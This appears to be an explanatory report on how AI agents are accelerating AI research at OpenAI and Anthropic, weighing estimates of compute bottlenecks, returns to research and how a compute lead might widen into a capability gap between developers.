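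Long Yue gives many of the September numbers in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news report. At the start of the year, the typical OpenAI researcher made limited use of coding agents. By mid-August, the top tenth were using over $7,000 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the median researcher used just over $600 worth. In June, the research division's agents began running for more total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked.

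*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this last figure measures how long agents run, not how many discoveries they make or how much better the models get. It therefore doesn't show a threefold speed-up in research. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a better training method.

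The number of experiments per active experimenter is a closer measure of research output. In August 2026 it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of compute also grew a lot over that period, and more compute lets researchers run more experiments even without help from AI. The company cautions against crediting agents with the whole increase.

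The kinds of work researchers give to agents are a better indication of how near the threshold is. Between January and August, agent use rose in every category of research work that OpenAI tracked. The biggest increases were in writing code for research and infrastructure, giving technical help and reviewing work, and launching and debugging experiments. Agents still did very little high-level planning, such as deciding what to work on or whether to continue a project.

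*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents could finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of agents a day. The weakness in inference code matters for compounding because more efficient inference lets the same chips run more automated researchers.

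Agents are better at some research tasks than others, an unevenness for which OpenAI named its November report *The jagged frontier*. This limits the overall speed-up. Suppose agents instantly do work that used to fill 80% of a researcher's time. The researcher can then get at most five times as much done, because the other 20% takes as long as before. If agents take over 95%, the limit rises to twenty times. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few kinds of task, which are the ones agents are worst at today. OpenAI expects these tasks to take up more of its researchers' time and perhaps become the new bottleneck, and it expects the overall pace of research to rise less than its usage figures.

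Outside testers also have trouble tracking these abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models.

### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than that. Cotra measures overall capability by effective compute, which combines compute and algorithmic efficiency. AI has sped up only the growth in efficiency, so that growth has to more than double for the overall pace to double. Suppose compute and efficiency each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two to four while compute still contributes one, efficiency has to contribute three. If efficiency used to contribute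 two thirds of the total, it would have to grow 2.5 times as fast.

Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speed-up, to allow for doubt about its size and how much of it is due to AI. Better methods depend on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, research effort rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Cotra therefore estimates a boost of about 10x today, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

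A 10x boost here means that every researcher gets ten working days for each calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra expects better models to increase the boost further, which would bring better models sooner. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simple example (not Cotra's own model) shows why the timing is so sensitive to the assumptions. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time a developer makes as much progress as used to take a year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the pace becomes infinite after one year. If each doubling instead requires two years' worth of the old progress, this happens after two years. If the required progress itself doubles each time, from one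 year's worth to two and then four, every doubling takes six months. The pace then reaches eight times the old pace after a year and keeps growing, but never becomes infinite.

The public data aren't enough to tell these cases apart. The 1.9-fold increase in AECI's growth rate is a comparison of averages over two periods, so it doesn't show whether growth was still speeding up in October 2026. Cotra's argument also gives a reason for caution. As improvements get harder to find, the boost from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at double speed.

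Davidson's response to the same METR report is more moderate. He thinks it clearly brings full automation closer, because AI is better at AI research than he had realised and is improving faster. His view on an intelligence explosion changed less. Since labour alone seems to have doubled the pace without running short of compute, he rejects the strongest bottleneck theories, which some economists hold. But he thinks a shortage could easily appear later, and that this was always the most plausible version of the bottleneck theory. Some methods may also work only at larger scale, in which case developers couldn't discover them without bigger training runs.

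Recent forecasts, however, seem to have underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, expects its models to lead the company's research by the middle of 2027. He thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year, a few months before OpenAI's target for its automated researcher. Superintelligence within a year would require the feedback to stay strong at every step from here, and there is little evidence that it will. There is considerably better evidence that AI systems will supply most research labour within a year or two.

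### Crossing three months apart

Suppose two developers have been improving at the same pace, with the follower three months behind, and that crossing the threshold immediately doubles a developer's pace. In the three months after the leader crosses, it makes as much progress as it used to make in six. The follower makes three months' progress at the old pace, which brings it to the threshold.

When the follower crosses the threshold, it is still three months behind the leader, but the gap is now equal to six months of progress at the old pace. If algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year, the leader's methods were 32% more efficient than the follower's when the leader crossed, and they are 73% more efficient when the follower crosses. After that, both developers move at double speed, so the follower stays three months behind and the efficiency gap stays at 73%.

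The gap is smaller if the developers have equally good methods and the leader's only advantage is putting AI to work on its research three months sooner. The leader is then 32% ahead when the follower starts doing the same, and at the doubled pace the follower needs six weeks to reach the level the leader had reached by then.

Either way, a near-tie becomes a large lead that keeps growing only if research speeds up to much more than double its current pace, or if the leader uses its early months to gain a lasting advantage, such as more chips.

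The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that the change is gradual. If the pace instead climbs steadily over twelve months until it has doubled, and the follower goes through the same climb three months later, the gap opens far more slowly:

| Months after the leader starts to speed up | Leader's advantage in efficiency, sudden change | Leader's advantage in efficiency, gradual change |
|---|---|---|
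| 0 | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 73% | 36% |
| 6 | 73% | 46% |
| 12 | 73% | 67% |
| 15 | 73% | 73% |

The leader ends up just as far ahead, but the follower has a year longer to copy its methods, buy chips or change course. A gradual change also has no clear moment of crossing. METR had months of data and unusual access, and still couldn't determine whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two in July, by October or not at all. If two developers were three months apart, outsiders might never know which crossed first.

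Anthropic's line is also hard to use for judging a race, because it compares a company with its own past. A slow developer could double its pace and cross the line while its models were still worse than those of a rival that hadn't crossed it. OpenAI's milestones avoid this problem because they refer to tasks, but for the same reason they can't be compared with Anthropic's line.

No published data compare how much AI has accelerated research at developers with different amounts of compute. METR studied one company, and its figure of 1.4 pools models from all developers, so there is no separate estimate for any rival. OpenAI's November report includes the company's own version of Epoch's capabilities index, but nobody has put it on a common baseline with Anthropic's. A comparison would require the same index for several developers, including their unreleased models, and the compute each spent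 on research. OpenAI had nearly 50% more chips than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but without such a comparison it is impossible to tell whether it has got more acceleration from them.

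## Whether more computing power buys proportionally more research

The calculations for two developers assumed that 20% more compute brings 20% more research effort once AI systems do the research. Most of the published debate is about a slightly different problem, the *compute bottleneck*. As software improves, a fixed stock of chips can run more and more AI researchers, but they might soon have too few chips to test their ideas. This shortage could slow AI progress a lot, but wouldn't necessarily help a developer with fewer chips keep up.

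### Many researchers and few chips

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 automated researchers and has enough other chips for 1,000 experiments at a time. It then finds a way to run its models with a tenth of the compute, so it can have 10,000 researchers but still only 1,000 experiments at a time. If each researcher needs its own experiment to make progress, 9,000 of them wait and research goes no faster. But the extra researchers might check each other's plans, discard weak ideas before testing them, and learn more from each result, which would speed up research without more experiments.

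Economists describe such cases with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that wants the same research at the lowest cost raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case having plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other.

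The usual formula for research effort with a constant σ is:

effort = [γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

*K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula turns into a simple product, K^γ · L^(1−γ). With equal weights and a fixed amount of experiment compute, extra researchers raise research effort as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
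|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | no increase | no increase | no increase |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 330x | no ceiling |

The rows from 0.5 to 2.58 are within a factor of three of each other for a tenfold increase in researchers, but very far apart for a thousandfold increase, which full automation might bring. A developer could therefore see substantial gains from its first AI researchers and still reach a limit later.

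### What four developers' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research using 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' time. They estimated σ from how much the companies increased their research compute per staff member in response.

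The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make them strong substitutes. With a σ this high, a shortage of experiments wouldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion, but one might still not happen if improvements became harder to find too quickly.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated an alternative version of the model, which replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used for training. An experiment on a model of fixed size gets cheaper every year, but researchers may need experiments close in size to the latest models, which keep growing. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour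 and experiments almost perfect complements. In that case, a software intelligence explosion would require improvements to get *easier* to find as methods got better. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set one off.

Both answers come from the same shift in companies' budgets from wages towards compute. If companies were buying computation, its price had fallen, and spending a larger share of their budgets on it means they were using it to replace something else. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, the price of each had risen faster than wages because training runs grew so much, and companies that spent a larger share on them despite the higher price probably couldn't do without them.

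It's hard to choose between the two versions from the data. The one based on raw compute uses better figures. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

The figures are also very rough. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the mix of chips that each company used is partly guesswork. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI instead estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much that year on the rest of its R&D compute as on the final runs for released models. An error in the ratio could distort the estimate of σ if the true ratio changed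 over the decade, but not if the error is the same factor for every company and year.

This affects the near-zero estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and research compute drops out of the regression. The near-zero σ then means only that headcounts barely responded to relative prices after controlling for training compute, which is weak evidence that experiments are indispensable. The estimate of 2.58 isn't much more reliable, so the study does little to settle the question.

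### Davidson's case against a hard ceiling

Without good figures for AI research, sceptics of an intelligence explosion borrowed figures from elsewhere. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, calculates that at this value even an unlimited number of AI researchers, however brilliant, could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as it does today. Estimates from other parts of the economy give ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

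Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The manufacturing studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the number of workers, but not their ability or speed. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that AI progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Factories also have fewer ways to work around a shortage of machines. AI researchers routinely use small experiments to predict how a full-sized system will perform, but a manufacturer can't test a washing machine by building a thousandth of one.

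Small experiments are the most important of these ways around a shortage. Researchers with plenty of time to think could test ideas on smaller models, extrapolate the results more carefully, and stop failing runs sooner. But the benefits of some methods are clear only in large models. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a problem, so its benefits weren't obvious. It later became a crucial optimisation for large ones. An AI researcher restricted to small tests in 2019 might have dropped the idea.

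Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks methods like this count only slightly against an intelligence explosion. They may make past progress look faster than it was, because old ideas became more valuable as training runs grew. But if companies measure their progress every few months, as Davidson guesses they do, training runs grow too little between measurements to distort the measurements much. Davidson wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

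Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a developer's training methods become twice as efficient, it can train twice as many test models of a given ability on the same chips. The number of researchers and the number of experiments then both double, and σ hardly matters because their ratio stays the same.

In Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments, more efficient training doesn't ease the bottleneck, because it makes the test models and the frontier model more powerful by the same factor. A test that was a hundredth the size of the frontier model still is. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has dropped significantly. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed,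 but it didn't.

This is a good argument against a σ close to zero, although it relies on measurements of algorithmic progress that may be misleading. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of methods that work better at larger scale. In that case, growing training runs could have kept measured progress up while experiments became scarcer. Changing some of the statistical assumptions could also alter the estimates of progress almost tenfold.

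Davidson guesses that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling, if there is one, at 30 or more times today's pace. Within that range, the exact value makes little difference until AI has multiplied the research workforce about 100,000-fold. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. Its standard for an explosion is demanding, since effective training compute must increase 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

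### How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from chips

If experiments matter this much, extra chips may have caused some of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli attributes less than half to AI, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute too.

The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt's appendix to the Redwood Research post on productivity at Anthropic. Greenblatt estimates that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is how many times faster staff work and compute is experiment compute. If AI makes staff four times as fast and compute stays the same, algorithms improve 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff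 don't speed up, so overall AI progress is 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress would require staff to work 5.3 times as fast.

Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents. He finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

In Tadepalli's version, each extra experiment is worth more when more good ideas are waiting to be tested. If the price per unit of compute stays the same however much the company buys, the company gains by raising research compute by the same factor as labour. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast with the same compute, and ten times as fast if compute also rises tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the tenfold increase and compute contributes 45%.

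According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI accounts for 44% of Anthropic's acceleration, research compute for 36%, and the unexplained causes that METR had already allowed for account for the remaining 20%. These shares depend heavily on Greenblatt's exponents. With a labour exponent of 0.7, AI's share would be 56%, and with 0.3 it would be 24%.

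Tadepalli also relies on remarks by Anthropic staff. One said people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another said AI let them try many more experiments at once, and a third said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". These remarks fit the argument, since running many more experiments takes more compute unless each one gets smaller. But we can't tell from them how much compute Anthropic added.

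METR's public statements are also consistent with Tadepalli's explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute isn't the same as research compute. It also expected no serious shortage of experiment compute in the next twelve months, and Tadepalli thinks this is true because Anthropic can assign more chips to research. But the redacted evidence may contain good reasons for METR's figure. Tadepalli also suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra experiments, since they became worthwhile only because of AI. In that case, the two estimates would differ mostly in how much of the same progress they attribute to AI.

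The weakest assumption, Tadepalli concedes, is that extra compute always costs the same. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, and both probably get more expensive as it adds more research compute. A company facing rising costs would add less compute, so AI would deserve more of the credit. By the figures Barlark reports, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, a company facing such prices would only double its research compute in response to a tenfold rise in productivity. Tadepalli finds it just as hard to believe that Anthropic was too slow to reassign its chips, because it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

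Anthropic's accounts offer only limited support for Tadepalli's claim. According to You, the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but it was already growing about fourfold a year before the acceleration began. Research compute can explain the acceleration only if it also started to grow faster. The share of compute spending that goes to serving customers has fallen since 2025, so the share for research and training has risen a little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute. If Anthropic keeps reporting this measure and separates experiments from training runs, outsiders could test the claim directly.

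Both explanations could be wrong. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. If so, its acceleration is weak evidence about how productive either AI researchers or extra chips are.

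Tadepalli's general point, that developers have more use for every chip when their researchers become more productive, is more reliable than the 44% figure. It holds whether or not it explains what happened at Anthropic.

### A shortage of experiments slows both developers

The debate about bottlenecks is mostly about whether AI progress can accelerate with a *fixed* stock of chips, but here one developer has more chips than the other. A leader with 20% more compute can have 20% more AI researchers and run 20% more experiments. If research uses only compute and has constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles research effort), the leader gets 20% more research effort than a follower using the same methods. This is true for any σ. Even if nine tenths of the AI researchers are waiting to run experiments, the leader still gets through experiments 20% faster.

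The follower's delay therefore stays at about 9.5% of the leader's time, as in the basic calculation. Scarce experiments instead weaken the feedback, because better software then increases research effort by less.

Greenblatt's exponents give a convenient example. Let AI labour be *A·C* and experiment compute be *C*. Research effort is then:

R = (A·C)^0.55 × C^0.45 = A^0.55 · C

Effort is still proportional to compute, but doubling efficiency now raises effort by only 46%. If the returns to research are r = 1.2 and AI labour's share is *s* = 0.55, the returns that drive the feedback are s·r = 0.66. Because this is below 1, progress slows down over time and the ratio between the two developers' efficiency has a limit. The limit is k^(r/(1−s·r)) whenever s·r is below 1, which comes to about 1.9 for k = 1.2.

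If only experiments count, *s* is zero and better software adds nothing to research effort. The limit is then k^r, or about 1.24. The table compares these cases with one in which experiments are never scarce. It assumes λ = 0.5, the same starting speed, and a leader that would need 12 months for a tenfold improvement if experiments weren't scarce.

| AI labour's share of research effort | Leader's time for a 10-fold improvement | Follower's delay | Efficiency ratio after a 10-fold improvement by the follower | Efficiency ratio after a 1,000-fold improvement by the follower | Eventual ratio |
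|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (experiments never scarce) | 12 months | 1.1 months | 1.28 | 2.5 | no limit |
| 0.55 | 15.6 months | 1.5 months | 1.20 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0 (only experiments count) | 22.1 months | 2.1 months | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.24 |

A bottleneck such as scarce experiments makes the capability gap between two developers smaller on any given day, but it puts the follower more months behind. Both developers take longer to make the same progress, and the follower's delay grows along with the time they take.

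The size of the eventual gap is very sensitive to the labour share. It would be about 3.9 with Greenblatt's alternative of 0.7, and about 1.4 with 0.3. The share may also change over time. If σ is below 1, the labour share falls as AI researchers become plentiful, and the eventual ratio falls towards 1.24. If σ is well above 1, the share rises towards 1 and the ratio has no limit at r = 1.2. The result also depends on Davidson's argument about experiments needing less compute. If better software multiplies experiments as much as it multiplies researchers, effort is again proportional to *A·C*, and the top row applies whatever σ is.

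### Where proportionality could fail

The leader keeps its full advantage in effort only if it can use 20% more compute as productively as the follower uses what it has. Duplicated work is the best-known reason it might not, and the calculations already allow for some duplication by setting λ at 0.5. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched the speedup its research got from AI by hiring more people, however many it hired. Extra chips mostly run extra copies of the same AI researcher, and these might well duplicate each other's work more than people do because they all have the same training. A leader could avoid some of this duplication by using its extra compute for larger experiments or for longer thinking about each idea.

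Each experiment also needs a certain amount of compute, so a small edge may bring no extra frontier-scale experiments, or twice as many. Suppose a useful test of a new training method takes 50 units of compute, and the follower has 100 units for such tests while the leader has 120. Both can run two at a time, and the leader has 20 units left over for smaller work. If the test takes 60 units instead, the leader can still run two but the follower can run only one. Over a year of tests of different sizes, the effect would mostly average out.

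Whitfill and Wu's way of counting near-frontier experiments raises a more serious problem. If the leader uses its 20% edge to train models that are 20% larger, a near-frontier experiment also becomes 20% larger, and the leader can run only as many as the follower. With σ near zero, it would then have no advantage in research effort, so its models would be larger but its methods would improve no faster than the follower's. To turn its edge into faster research, the leader would have to keep its training runs at the follower's size, which a company competing for customers may not want to do.

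Methods that work better at scale partly make up for this. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each calculation uses only part of the model. It might improve efficiency by 1.1x in a training run of 10^20 calculations and by 4x in one of 10^25. If the benefit rises smoothly in between, a developer with 20% more compute gets only about 2% more efficiency from the idea. Ten such ideas together would give it about 22% more.

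Extra compute adds experiments more easily than it saves time. A large training run takes months, and some research has to wait for its results. More chips can shorten a run up to a point, but developers often use them to train a larger model in the same time. Suppose the leader spends 3 of its 12 months waiting for results that no amount of compute can speed up. The follower is then 9.5% slower only in the other nine months, which delays it by 26 days instead of 35. Now suppose automation compresses those nine months into one while the waiting stays the same. The follower then takes about three days longer than the leader to complete a four-month cycle, so the compute edge hardly matters. Greenblatt doubts that this kind of limit is important. In the Redwood Research appendix, he notes that running more experiments in parallel is worse than running each one faster, but he doesn't think this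 makes a huge difference in practice.

Finally, research doesn't yet use only compute. If people still make some of the decisions, and both companies have equally good people, the leader has 20% more of everything except human judgement. Tadepalli's earlier model, which separates the tasks AI can do from those only people can do, gives a rough estimate of the effect if σ between tasks is 0.61. The model leaves out experiment compute. Suppose AI can do 80% of the tasks and a company can run AI labour equivalent to 100 researchers for each human one. In that model, 20% more compute gives the company only about 6% more research. With AI labour equivalent to 1,000 researchers for each human, it gives less than 2%, because the human tasks are the bottleneck. A compute edge would therefore help least just before full automation, when AI labour is abundant but research still depends on a few human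 tasks. It would regain its full value once AI systems could do those tasks too.

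## Whether extra research keeps paying off

Even if 20% more chips give the leader 20% more research effort, the capability gap widens only if the extra effort still finds enough improvements. This depends on the returns to research, r, which published estimates put anywhere from below 1 to about 4. At the low end, a 20% compute lead barely improves the leader's methods, while at the high end it could open an enormous gap, though perhaps only for a few weeks.

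### Estimates from past progress

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. If efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) relies most on Epoch AI's work on image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image recognition program to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

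These figures leave out improvements that developers make after the main phase of training, and they don't fully count new abilities, as opposed to ways of getting old ones with less compute. Eth and Davidson think correcting for each omission could double r, and their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. They lower that range to between 0.5 and 2 for a developer whose stock of chips has stopped growing, because past researchers had more compute every year.

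Tadepalli compares this work with other estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, growing compute | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson, fixed compute | not given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
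| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The estimates also aren't all independent, since Forethought starts from the same image recognition data as Eth and Davidson. Author counts are a poor measure of research effort, too. As Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, a narrow definition of the field misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, while a broad one includes people whose work didn't help.

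In the newest estimate, Tadepalli's, efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading developers grows about 2.4-fold, so r is barely above 1. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, r was above 1 in 56% of draws. A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49%, because the model also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough. The most important unknown was how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of that range and in 85% of those from the fastest fifth.

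Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if Ho and Whitfill's values stayed constant after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But this calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which is oddly high. With the same r and a λ of 0.5, the tenfold speedup would take more than three and a half years.

### How growing compute distorts the estimates

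All these estimates come from years when developers' compute was growing fast, which makes r look higher in two ways. More chips let researchers run more experiments, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to people came from hardware. Each increase in the scale of training runs also gave developers new, easy improvements that only work at that scale, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips will run out of these.

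Two measurements of image recognition suggest how large the second effect could be. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months, but OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Forethought uses the ratio of these figures to cut its estimate of r by almost half.

For the first effect, Tadepalli finds that counting experiment compute as a research input alongside staff raises the estimated growth in inputs from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold a year and lowers r from 1.07 to 0.8.

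The evidence that counts most against a high r comes from the study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues cited earlier for its finding that methods improve faster at large scale. According to Tadepalli, they retrained older model designs with and without certain innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, so improvements that help equally at any scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. Dividing the annual growth rate this implies by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth would give an r of about 0.1. Tadepalli gives this source a weight of only one sixth, and the other three sources would each give an r between 1.07 and 1.36.

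If most methods depend on scale, software alone will bring less progress than the historical trend suggests, and the developer with the most compute will get more out of each discovery. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) · T

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. Better methods help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more chips.

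If research can't raise capability past the square of training compute, a follower with 100 units of compute stops at 10,000 and a leader with 120 stops at 14,400. The leader's 20% compute edge gives it a permanent 44% advantage in capability. With 11 times the follower's compute, its limit would be 121 times as high. Real methods are less extreme. In Davidson's hypothetical example of a method that works better at scale, 20% more compute added only about 2% to the benefit.

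A good reply to this evidence is that developers may have found methods for large training runs because they kept making their runs larger and had little reason to look for anything else. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that human or AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. A follower with fewer chips would have the strongest reason to try, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

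### Forethought's simulation

Forethought tries to turn all this into a forecast. The simulation by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and holds compute constant from then on. Its central value for r comes from a chain of adjustments to the image recognition figure:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
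|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models smarter | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training phase | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales to explore | 1.7 |
| The easiest improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The adjustments first nearly triple r and then cut it by more than two thirds, so the final figure is close to the original. Most of the adjustments are based on judgement or limited data, and slightly different assumptions for two or three of them would put r well below 1 or above 2.

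The simulation also needs an estimate of how much software progress speeds up when automation arrives. Forethought surveyed five AI researchers, whose average answer implied that software would improve 10 times as fast. The figure rose to 28 when the researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately. A simple economic formula gave 15. Forethought chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a middle value of 8.

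Finally, the simulation needs a limit on how efficient software can get, which Forethought considers the shakiest part of the model. Forethought guesses that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore allow a 10,000-fold improvement, give or take a factor of 100. Forethought then adds a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion for surpassing the brain, because the brain learns from relatively little data, much of it irrelevant to the person's work. Altogether, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient.

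In about 60% of runs, software improvements alone produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and in about 20% they produce more than ten. A year of AI progress here means a year of combined gains from compute and software at the recent pace. Forethought assumes that each contributed half of those gains, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

These percentages are weak evidence about whether progress feeds on itself. If software kept improving at its initial speed, Forethought's range for the speed-up would give a chance of about 60% for three years of progress in one year, and about 17% for ten years of progress. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. The chance of three years of progress within four months would be about 21% at a constant speed, compared with 41% in the simulation.

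The difference matters for a lead because a one-off jump in speed widens the gap only until the follower makes the same jump. So someone can accept Forethought's 60% and still doubt that leads compound.

### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues start from AI systems as they are now, instead of from full automation. They ask when better AI would keep speeding up AI progress with no growth in compute or staff. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their condition multiplies three quantities:

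returns to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better efficiency > 1

They put the first at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. (These inputs include compute, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the values of r above.) The third is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The feedback then sustains itself if those 4.5 points double the research effort, which requires each point to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

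The estimated productivity gain is about 9% per point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive.

Even an average of 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes only staff productivity, and research depends on experiments too. With the formula Greenblatt uses for algorithmic progress, staff who work four times as fast make only about 2.15 times as much progress, or roughly 5% per point.

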